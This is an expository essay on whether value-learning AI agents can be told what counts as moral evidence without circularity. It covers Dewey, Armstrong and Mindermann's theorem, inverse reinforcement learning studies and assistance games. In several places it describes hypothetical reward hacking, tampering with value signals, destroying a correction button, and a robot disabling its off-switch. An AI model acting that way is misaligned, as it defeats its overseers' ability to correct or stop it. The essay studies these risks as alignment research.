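# Can an agent be told what counts as moral evidence without circularity?

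## Learning values from evidence and the circularity problem

Value learning is a proposed way of building an artificial agent without first writing down everything it should aim for. The agent starts out uncertain about what is valuable, treats what people say and do as evidence, and acts on its best current estimate. Doctors and astronomers can usually explain why a blood test or a spectrum bears on their question. But an explanation of why an observation bears on what matters looks like a judgement about what matters, or at least about the people whose values are at issue. If the agent should learn that judgement from evidence too, it seems to need another judgement about what counts as evidence for the first. Philosophers have long known this as a general problem about justification. It is also a practical problem for designers of agents, because someone has to write the program that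 determines what the agent treats as evidence.

### Dewey's value learner

*Value Learning*, an overview page on LessWrong, a discussion site largely about AI and rationality, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey began from I. J. Good's theory that ultraintelligent machines would improve themselves repeatedly, after which the fate of human values would depend on those machines' goals. In reinforcement learning, a common way to give a machine a goal, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns to maximize their total. Dewey objected that such an agent's goal is reward, while people want other things from it, so the agent would succeed by its own standard if it found a way to collect the reward without doing the useful work.

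His alternative is the value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function it should maximise and updates on evidence about it. A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories by how good they are. Dewey gives the agent a pool of them, together with a probability for each one given the agent's history, meaning the record of what it has done and observed. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected score:

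V(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Here h is a complete history that might follow if the agent takes action a. The bracket is the average score of h over every utility function U in the pool, with each U weighted by its probability given the evidence in h. The outer sum averages this result over the possible histories.

Suppose such an agent is deciding whether to drain a marsh. One utility function in its pool scores draining at 10, another scores it at −20, and both score leaving the marsh alone at 0. If the agent gives the first function a probability of 0.6 and expects no further evidence, draining has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the agent leaves the marsh alone. The first function is more probable, but the agent also takes into account how bad draining would be if the second is correct.

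The formula contains two probabilities. P(h | past, a) is a forecast, so the agent can correct its model of the world by comparing the forecast with what happens. It cannot correct P(U | h) this way, because it never observes the right utility function directly. Dewey acknowledges this in his abstract, where he writes that a value learner can learn any initially unknown utility function provided that its designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function".

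### One report, three meanings

The standard account of learning from evidence is Bayesian. An agent gives each hypothesis a *prior*, its probability before some observation. Each hypothesis also has a *likelihood*, the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. The agent multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives each hypothesis a *posterior*, its probability after the observation.

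Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to an act being wrong and 0.5 to its being permissible. An adviser then tells the agent that the act is wrong. If the agent assumes that the adviser is right 90% of the time, the likelihood of this report is 0.9 if the act is wrong and 0.1 if it is permissible. The agent's posterior probability that the act is wrong is then 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. Other assumptions about the adviser would give other posteriors.

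| What the agent assumes about the adviser | Chance of hearing "wrong" if the act is wrong | Chance of hearing "wrong" if it is permissible | Posterior for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inverted (correct 10% of the time) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In every row, the adviser says the same word and the arithmetic is correct. The rows differ only in the two middle columns, which are a small example of an *interpretation rule*. Such a rule specifies how probable each observation is under each hypothesis about values, and so what the observation is evidence for. An agent unsure which row is right would need something more than the adviser's report to choose between them, because the report had the same prior probability, one half, in every row.

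Someone who suspects that a thermometer reads backwards can test it in ice and then in boiling water. There is no obvious equivalent test for a moral adviser. The hypothesis that an act is wrong does not, by itself, predict what any adviser will say. It does so only with a further premise about the adviser's moral competence, for instance that she tends to recognise wrong acts. This is called a *normative assumption*, a premise about what someone values, or what counts as their mistake, that observation alone does not supply.

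The designer also makes choices in setting the prior. A utility function that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the agent observes, so the designer's choice of which functions to include limits what the agent can come to believe. Enough evidence can correct a prior that merely gives the wrong functions too much probability, but if the rule for interpreting evidence is wrong, each new observation can make the agent's beliefs less accurate.

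### What the agent is supposed to find out

"Learning values" can mean learning what certain people value or learning what is morally right. Suppose nearly everyone in a society approves of slavery. Their approval is excellent evidence of what they value, but it may be weak evidence of whether slavery is permissible. An agent built for one of these tasks would therefore misinterpret such evidence if it were used for the other.

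What people value seems to be a matter of psychology, but hypotheses about it predict behaviour only when combined with a *planner*, a model of how a person turns values into behaviour, mistakes included. A man who keeps smoking may value smoking, or he may value his health and be bad at acting on it. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) sets out the most demanding version of the task. The agent must learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, so that by maximising it the agent can do better for them than they could do for themselves. Shah assumes that the designer has unlimited computing power and almost any data, including what a person would do in a simulated environment with false memories of the life that led there. One reader replied that even these data would need interpreting, because many goals fit the same actions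 and looking inside the brain does not settle how to read what is there. The reader added that the right interpretation is not an objective fact that a machine could discover, so somebody has to specify it or a way of specifying it.

There may also be no single set of values to find. In the discussion of Shah's post, one participant pointed out that a person given different experiences develops different values. Shah agreed that a person's considered goals could depend on which convincing moral arguments they hear. In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), Joel Saarinen goes further and doubts that there is one fixed set of human values. For example, people think it is fine to leave a party early, but not if it is their sister's bachelorette party.

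Saarinen also gives an example of a measurement problem. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice likes cookies more, but she rates the pleasure at 1 unit and Bob rates it at 3.5, because nothing ensures that their units are the same size. Their ratings can't be compared without an exchange rate, which the ratings themselves don't provide. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, whose theory Saarinen reviews, conclude that there is no fact about who ought to get the cookie, and that whatever Alice and Bob settle on is a convention that could have been different. The agent then doesn't have to search for a hidden truth, but it still needs to know which settlements are acceptable conventions and which ones Bob imposed by taking the cookie.

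Moral rightness raises a harder version of the problem. Someone could know everything about what a group of people value and still wonder whether they are right to value it. The available evidence consists of verdicts, intuitions and arguments, and its weight depends on how well the people who produce it track moral truth. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truth exists and, if so, whether it influences what people think. Without such an influence, it is unclear where a likelihood like the 0.9 in the table could come from. One possible response is to hold that being right consists in being what certain people would value under suitable conditions. Learning what is right and learning what people value then become a single task, but this relies on a large premise about the nature of morality, which the agent did not learn from evidence either.

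### The regress

An agent's interpretation rule, R1, determines how its observations bear on values. If the designer is unsure whether R1 is correct, the agent could try to learn R1 as well. To do so, it would need another interpretation rule, R2, to determine how observations count for or against R1. If the designer is also unsure of R2, the agent would need R3 to learn it, and so on. This is the regress, in which each interpretation rule needs a further rule to justify or learn it.

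Ancient sceptics described the general pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on skepticism, reconstructs an argument known as Agrippa's trilemma. Someone asserts a claim, and the sceptic asks for a reason. If the speaker gives one, the sceptic asks for a reason for that. Either the reasons go on without end, or they return to something the speaker has already used, or they stop at a claim for which the speaker gives no reason. The sceptic holds that none of these justifies anything and recommends suspending judgement. The argument needs a premise against each way out, and every one of those premises has found philosophers to reject it. Foundationalists, for instance, hold that some beliefs are justified without resting on other beliefs, many of them citing experience as what does the justifying. (Applied to theories of knowledge themselves, the trilemma becomes what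 Roderick Chisholm called the problem of the criterion.)

A value learner's interpretation rules could form an endless series, form a circle, or stop at some level. An endless series would need a separate rule at every level. No one can write out infinitely many unrelated rules, so the designer would have to generate them from a finite recipe, which the agent would not have learned. In a circle, the agent would judge its interpretation rule by the values it had learned with that rule. If the rules stopped at some level, the designer would have to install the rule there.

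Any program that runs has some code in place before its first observation, so it cannot have learned all its rules from evidence. But an unlearned rule can still be justified. Its designer may have good reasons for installing it, just as an engineer may have good reasons for trusting a sensor that cannot test itself. The sceptic will ask the designer to justify those reasons too. That demand is no easier for her to meet than for the machine, although she can at least draw on everything people already know about one another.

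### Definitions, arguments and methods that go in circles

People who call value learning circular may have any of several complaints in mind, and these are not equally serious.

One circularity problem concerns definitions. Suppose a designer defines moral evidence as whatever a sound moral reasoner would take into account, and a sound moral reasoner as one who responds correctly to moral evidence. Each definition depends on the other, but that alone need not make them unusable. Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, give the example of how mathematicians define powers of a number: m to the power 0 is 1, and m to the power n + 1 is m to the power n, multiplied by m. This defines one power in terms of another, but it is circular only in appearance, because every calculation works down to the power 0, where it ends.

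Other definitions are circular all the way through. Gupta and Mackereth give the example of an invented predicate G, which applies to Socrates, to Plato if G applies to Plato, and to Aristotle if G does *not* apply to Aristotle. Socrates is therefore G, and nobody outside the three is. The definition confirms whichever assumption we start with about Plato, but contradicts whichever we start with about Aristotle, so his status keeps flipping. The definition of moral evidence above treats every candidate the way G treats Plato. If we assume that dreams are moral evidence, then people who heed their dreams are sound reasoners, and sound reasoners do take dreams into account. The definition equally confirms the assumption that dreams are not evidence. It has no fixed case like that of 0, and adding some would mean installing a stopping point.

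An argument can also assume its own conclusion, as in "These advisers are reliable, because what they tell us is true, and we know it is true because they are reliable." This argument gives us no reason to believe the advisers are reliable, whether or not they are.

The complaint that matters most for value learning is about methods that nobody can check without using them. The epistemologist William Alston called this *epistemic circularity*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains it with his example of sense perception. To show that perception is reliable, one could collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many turn out true. This argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises, but checking whether those beliefs are true requires more perception. Thomas Reid made the point in the eighteenth century with the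 example of a man whose honesty is in doubt. Asking him whether he is honest is useless, because he will say yes either way.

A case by Jonathan Vogel in the same article applies almost directly to the value learner. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge shows. Each time it reads "F", she notes the reading and also that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge has never been wrong. Suppose an agent that assumes its adviser is 90% reliable assesses her in the same way. When the adviser calls an act wrong, the agent concludes that the act is probably wrong and marks her as correct. An agent that assumes its adviser is inverted concludes from the same verdict that the act is probably permissible and marks her as mistaken. After a hundred verdicts, the first agent has recorded her as right every time and the second as wrong every time, so each has "confirmed"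 the rule it started with.

How serious this circularity is depends on a dispute about knowledge. For reliabilists such as Alston, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable source produced it, whether or not anyone has shown the source to be reliable. On that view, a value learner with a good interpretation rule does learn about values, even if no one can prove the rule without circularity. Vogel and Richard Fumerton take the ease of such learning as a reason to reject reliabilism. Alston himself conceded that a crystal-ball gazer can equally claim that if gazing is reliable, its record will show it, so this kind of argument cannot separate trustworthy methods from the rest. A designer has to make that distinction before switching the agent on, and reliabilism doesn't help her choose an interpretation rule, even though it allows that she might succeed without a proof.

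### Has anyone written the rule?

In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (February 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a fixed, simple procedure that takes in a material description of the universe, or a stream of observations, and returns ideal values. He claimed that no one had offered satisfactory pseudocode for any variant of this problem, even in principle. That includes the narrow variant, in which the procedure only has to identify a limited task, such as developing molecular nanotechnology, using it to make one strawberry, and then stopping with few side effects.

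He did not claim that this is impossible. He argued that a full description of what people want from the future would be extremely long, but that all that complexity is in some sense already in human brains, so the instruction for extracting it might be short. He saw no strong reason to expect the narrow form to require a very complex rule. The reader who replied to Shah was less hopeful about short instructions, arguing that even pointing a machine at "the human" is hard and that human inconsistency leaves further choices open.

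The main obstacle Yudkowsky identifies is that human signals can be wrong and can be altered. An agent told to maximise one utility function if a signal reads 1 and another if it reads 2 has an incentive to set the signal to whichever number goes with the function that is easier to maximise. If people are supposed to press a button when something goes wrong, some of the agent's plans will go wrong in ways people notice too late, and others will involve destroying the button or changing the people.

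He then asked for a procedure by which an agent could learn the rule for learning values. The only suggestion he found was to set up a channel that signals correct answers and search for a program that fits it, but that channel would depend on the same fallible, alterable humans. He also worried that a learned rule might be too opaque for anyone to tell whether it would hold up outside the conditions in which it was developed. For example, the rule "Something good just happened if the humans smiled" might work very well on a small scale but fail beyond it.

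June Ku, for one, has since claimed to have such a rule. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) presents "a fully technical ethical goal function for AI". It assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. These assumptions are enormous, but they do not disqualify it, because Yudkowsky had asked for a solution in principle. Ku's procedure attributes beliefs and values to a brain in two stages. The first selects a decision algorithm that matches the structure of the brain's causal processes and gives the most compressed account of the brain's behaviour.

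That proposal has not settled the question. In 2024, one informed reader commented on Saarinen's post, which reviews several other approaches, that they were still dissatisfied with every proposal so far. People are still making new attempts, such as Roger Dearnaley's December 2025 post on grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology, which is listed in LessWrong's *Value Learning* index.

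Ku's attempt also makes it easy to see which part is not learned. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* (2021), a discussion of her work, she addressed the worry that beliefs and desires don't really exist in the physical world for a machine to find. She answered with functionalism, the view that a physical state counts as a belief or a desire when it plays the right role. Many philosophers would accept that. But her agent starts with a rule for interpreting brains, which specifies which role is the right one and treats the most compressed account of a brain as the one that reveals what its owner values. The agent does not learn this rule by examining brains.

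## Why behaviour alone does not reveal how to interpret it

Ku's agent can interpret people because its designer gave it a rule for doing so. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a designer cannot avoid choosing the rule by having the agent work it out from watching people, however long it watches. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations, which helps scientists choose between theories that fit the same data, does not solve the problem.

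### Policies, rewards and planners

The proof describes a person with three mathematical objects. A *policy*, π, specifies what the person does in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. Researchers in this field usually represent a person's values this way, and the sum of the rewards along a history is that history's utility. The planner, p, is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy.

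To claim that someone has certain values and acts on them, well or badly, is then to claim that

p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function that satisfy this equation are *compatible* with the person's behaviour.

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows how the environment works and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore predict every action and has nothing left to learn from watching. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

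The planner matters here for the same reason that the adviser's reliability mattered in the earlier example. If the person has reward function R, the probability of the observed behaviour is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The first factor is 1 if planner p turns R into π, and 0 otherwise. The rest depends on P(p), the probability the observer assigns to each planner in advance. Without those probabilities, the likelihood is undefined, so the behaviour is not evidence for one reward function over another.

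### Three explanations that always fit

Suppose a man smokes at parties and turns down cigarettes at home. Most of us would guess that he would rather not smoke, but gives in when everyone around him is smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three other explanations, which they call *degenerate*, for this or any other pattern of behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Why he smokes at parties but not at home |
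|---|---|---|
| Ignores reward and always returns his actual policy | 0 for everything | He does it whatever he values, and he values nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly this and gets it |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates exactly this and always does the worst thing available |

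The planner in the second row looks only one step ahead, but it counts as perfectly rational for this reward function because it collects the highest available reward at every step. The planner in the third row is perfectly anti-rational for the same reason.

An agent trying to help this man would do something different in each case. On the first explanation, nothing it could do would matter to him. On the second, it should keep him supplied with cigarettes at parties. On the third, it should get him to smoke at home and never at parties. If our ordinary guess is right, it should help him say no.

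Each explanation reproduces his whole policy, so all of them correctly predict what he does in every situation. Watching him in more situations therefore won't help the agent choose between them. Asking him won't help either, because his answer is another action that the policy already includes.

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The planner in the first row is enough to prove this, because it returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. So a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, including one that scores their misery as the best possible outcome.

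An agent this ignorant has no safe policy. Its *regret* is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward its own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the agent must choose once between two acts, each worth between −1 and 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, if it picks an act worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin would limit its expected regret to 1, but no policy can guarantee less than that.

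### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended explanation

All three degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists routinely reject contrived theories. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them has to contain more or less all of them. An agent that favours simplicity gives shorter programs a higher prior. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves the prior.

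Surprisingly, the degenerate explanations are simple by this measure. A program that produces the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function needs only one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the person's policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the first row of the table, the program wraps the policy in a function that discards its input, and adds a reward of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c is the total length of the extra instructions.

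Another construction starts from the intended pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same policy as p applied to R. Converting one pair into the other takes only two minus signs, so they have nearly the same complexity. Yet the negated pair describes a person who is fairly good at getting what they don't want, rather than what they do want.

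This reversed pair would be dangerous for a value learner that uses Dewey's formula. If the agent gives R a probability of w and −R a probability of v, and considers nothing else, an act that scores V under R has an expected score of (w − v) × V. The agent therefore does what the person wants if w is slightly larger than v, and does the opposite as effectively as it can if v is slightly larger. Observing the person's behaviour could not change the ratio of w to v, because both hypotheses predict all of it equally well, so the ratio depends on a few bits of program length.

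Those few bits depend on the programming language. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair, which would make it the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and state their result only for "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions above are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, nobody could design the language with the "0" without already knowing the intended pair.

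Other measures of simplicity do not seem to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest when running time counts as well as length, although for two of the three they have to let the planner read the reward function's source code. If we limit only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, each degenerate pair meets one limit or the other, because either its planner or its reward function is trivial. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

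### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not how complex the intended pair is. The constants matter here. Suppose the extra instructions take up 20 bits. That is tiny compared with a description of a human being, but if every bit halves the prior, a hypothesis 20 bits shorter than another starts out about a million times more probable. So if the intended pair were the shortest way of generating a person's behaviour, an agent that favours simplicity could still strongly prefer it to the degenerate ones.

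Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the intended pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is well above the minimum. They present this as a conjecture and argue for it informally, since defining that pair precisely would probably already solve the problem of finding it.

Their first argument is that human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair is complex because it has to get the size of every such bias right in every situation. But human behaviour is complex too, and a program that generates it may already contain most of this detail.

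The second argument deals with that reply. Even someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide which parts of it are mistakes, and people decide this differently. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't settle these questions, the intended pair must contain extra information, which means its program has to generate both the behaviour and a long record of which parts are mistakes. This seems to be the strongest of their arguments, although people also disagree about questions that have simple answers.

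Finally, they point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate values from mistakes. They call this indicative rather than a proof, which seems right.

The argument may also prove too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and this split has degenerate versions too, such as putting the entire history into the laws and leaving the starting conditions empty. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. Physicists mostly want predictions, which any split that generates the right history provides, whereas a value learner needs the reward function on its own so that it can do better for the person than the person does. But physicists also need the right split to know what would have happened under other starting conditions. I think this comparison weakens the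 informal argument about the intended pair's complexity. It does not remove the problem of the reversed pair, which would be nearly as simple as the intended one even if the intended one were the simplest of all.

### How this differs from ordinary ambiguity

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and researchers knew it was ambiguous long before this result. Armstrong and Mindermann build on work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguish two sources of ambiguity. One is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order.

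Behaviour in a single environment may also reveal too little. Suppose a woman walks to work across a bridge every day. She might like the bridge, or it might just be on the shortest route. If we know that she always chooses the best route by her own standards, we can open a shorter path and see whether she takes it. With enough variations of this kind, an observer can remove this ambiguity.

That method works only because we know her planner. If we don't, her switch to the new path could mean that she cares about time, or that she loves the bridge and can't resist trying new paths. Opening more paths wouldn't settle the question, because each further choice would allow the same two readings. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming that people are optimal, or *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones.

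### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

People's mistakes are systematic, however, rather than random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational can't tell whether she wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Shah and his co-authors tested whether a program could learn the planner from data.

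The researchers used simulated mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each maze. Of the twelve simulated demonstrators, one planned perfectly and five had human-like biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or being overconfident about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. A neural network that approximates step-by-step planning served as the planner. The researchers could adjust the network until its actions matched a demonstrator's, or keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function instead.

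They tried two main ways of learning a planner from 8,000 demonstrations. In one, they gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of them, so that it could learn the planner first and then infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward the resulting plans earned.

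| How the program got its planner | Reward earned, as a share of the maximum (average over twelve demonstrators) |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Both main learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption. We would expect the result in the last row from the theorem, because nothing in that program favoured a sensible planner over a degenerate one. It scored 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred depended little on which demonstrator it observed. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started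 from a perfect planner. A designer who chose between the two programs by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

The paper's own verdict was mixed. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm in place of the network scored 98.1%, while the learning methods scored between 86% and 89%. The paper concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. But the result reversed when the demonstrator was noisy but otherwise perfect. The same exact algorithm then scored only 8.7%, while both main learning methods scored about 91%.

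Better networks may reduce the inaccuracy, but both methods also need assumptions that no network can supply. Both assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes. That alone does not rule out the reversed pair, because someone could be consistently anti-rational. So one method also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the other assumes that somebody already knows the true rewards for some tasks.

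Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight types of departure from perfect planning. Seven of them, at the right strength, made it easier to infer what someone values, provided the observer knew how that person planned. For example, a driver who plans well may merge in the same way whether or not she likes to go fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while a short-sighted one who doesn't stays in her lane, so their behaviour reveals more. But an observer that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could end up with less accurate beliefs than if it had ignored the behaviour. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

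Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they had no independent way to find out what real people value. If they had asked subjects to report their rewards, they would have had the same problem as the robot, because they would have needed a theory of how those reports go wrong. With a mistaken theory, "we would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

The planner doesn't have to be perfect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out to give necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. More recent methods model people more realistically. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot's first demonstrations come from people who may be neglecting some features of the task. The researchers then direct people's attention to those features, collect more demonstrations, and interpret these with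 a separate set of attention weights. They still assume that the same reward function lies behind both sets of demonstrations, and they tune the weights on simulated human feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's shortcomings treat their policies as fixed, and studies people who are still learning. These methods replace crude assumptions about people with better ones, but none gets its planner from behaviour alone.

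### Reading people, texts and brains

One objection is that people work out each other's values all the time. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu.

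These inferences are good, but they assume that people tend to want whatever helps them get the other things they want. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this and calls it the instrumental rationality assumption. If we assumed the opposite, the flu shot would suggest that Miriam wants the flu, because the shot makes her less likely to catch it.

This is essentially how Armstrong and Mindermann answer the objection. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Since people still reach similar conclusions about one another, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. This reply explains why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right, because people who share a mistaken assumption would agree too. Shared assumptions may still be what an agent needs to help people by their own standards, but they are weaker support if it has to find out what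 is morally right.

An agent might then try to acquire these shared assumptions by reading, since people have written a great deal about what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong (2020) replies in *Learning human preferences* that writing is behaviour too. One simple explanation of everything people have written is that they are perfectly rational and say whatever serves their purposes, like a dishonest politician giving a speech. An agent that accepted this explanation would learn from a psychology paper only that its author was the kind of person who writes such papers.

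He describes an optimistic possibility and a pessimistic one, and the theorem does not determine which is true. In the optimistic case, designers label a few examples of biases and preferences, the agent generalises correctly from them, and it can then understand the rest of the literature as its authors meant it. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate, so the agent forms categories that fit the labelled examples but are wrong beyond them. For instance, he thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a matter of taste. Sammy Martin, a reader, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect one more than the other. Martin expected this to reduce the number of labels the agent needs, though not to zero.

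Brain data are more promising, because the theorem concerns only what people do, and two people can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and may want either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she calls his bet after working out from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money, but if she calls after judging from his confident manner that she will probably lose, she wants to flatter him. Someone who could see which calculation she performed could tell these motives apart. But they would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob's manner and her chance of winning, and brain data alone don't identify those parts.

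Even a complete and labelled program may not contain anything that is clearly a preference. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that starts by pressing the first of two buttons and changes buttons each time an outside observer presses a switch. Even though we know everything about how the machine works, we could describe it as wanting to obey the switch, or as preferring the first button and malfunctioning half the time.

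An agent's values are easier to identify when its program has one part that scores outcomes and another that chooses actions by those scores. The post *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short rule that looks for this structure in an agent's code and, if it finds it, returns the scoring part as the agent's reward function. The rule can be far simpler than the values it extracts, which supports Yudkowsky's hope for a short instruction. A human brain isn't divided this neatly, so a rule for people would have to be more elaborate and include assumptions about how human minds work. Ku's rule is of this kind, and the theorem does not apply to it directly because the rule uses more than behaviour.

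## Fixing in advance what counts as evidence

If an agent cannot work out an interpretation rule from behaviour alone, its designer can choose one and build it in, and the regress ends with that choice. Most systems that learn what people want work this way, and their designers usually have sensible reasons for the rule they pick. The designers' assumptions are easier to judge once we separate them from the system's learning.

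### Human behaviour as the source

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out three principles for designing machines. The first two are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, and that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". This stipulates what counts as evidence, and the machine has no way to question it.

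The first principle also involves a choice, because it makes preferences what the agent has to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. Someone who calls an act cruel is describing it as well as ranking it below others. Using a single scale of utility also means assuming people can weigh all their values against one another, which may be false.

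Russell and his colleagues express the principles mathematically in *assistance games*. The simplest has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the human's payoff, but only she knows the payoff function. The robot is therefore a value learner, and its evidence comes from playing the game with her. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as though nobody were watching, but here she can act in order to teach. For instance, she might load one plate into the dishwasher slowly because the robot will load the rest.

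Such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. In the marsh example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the utility function that scores draining at 10, and 0.2 to the one that scores it at −20. Draining has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so an agent acting alone would drain the marsh. Now suppose the marsh's owner knows which function is right and can switch the agent off. She will let it drain the marsh if the first function is right and stop it if the second is, so waiting for her decision has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Russell reports the general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never expects to lose by letting her switch it off.

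This result depends on what the robot takes the switch to mean. The figure of 8 is based on the assumption that the owner presses it exactly when draining would be bad. If she pressed it at random, half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The robot defers because its designer told it that the owner's decisions are informative.

### A formula for imperfect choices

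Since people make mistakes, designers need a rule that allows for them. The most common one, the *Boltzmann* model, assigns a probability to each option c that a person with reward function r might choose:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ open to her. The number β measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. Suppose she has two options and one is worth 2 more to her than the other. She picks the better option half the time if β is 0, 88% of the time if β is 1, and 99.8% of the time if β is 3. The formula makes the noisy rationality described earlier precise and supplies the likelihoods that Bayesian learning requires.

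*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for using the Boltzmann model. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain margin of the best available, many patterns of choice would fit. The Boltzmann model is the most random of these, so it assumes as little as possible beyond what we know. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

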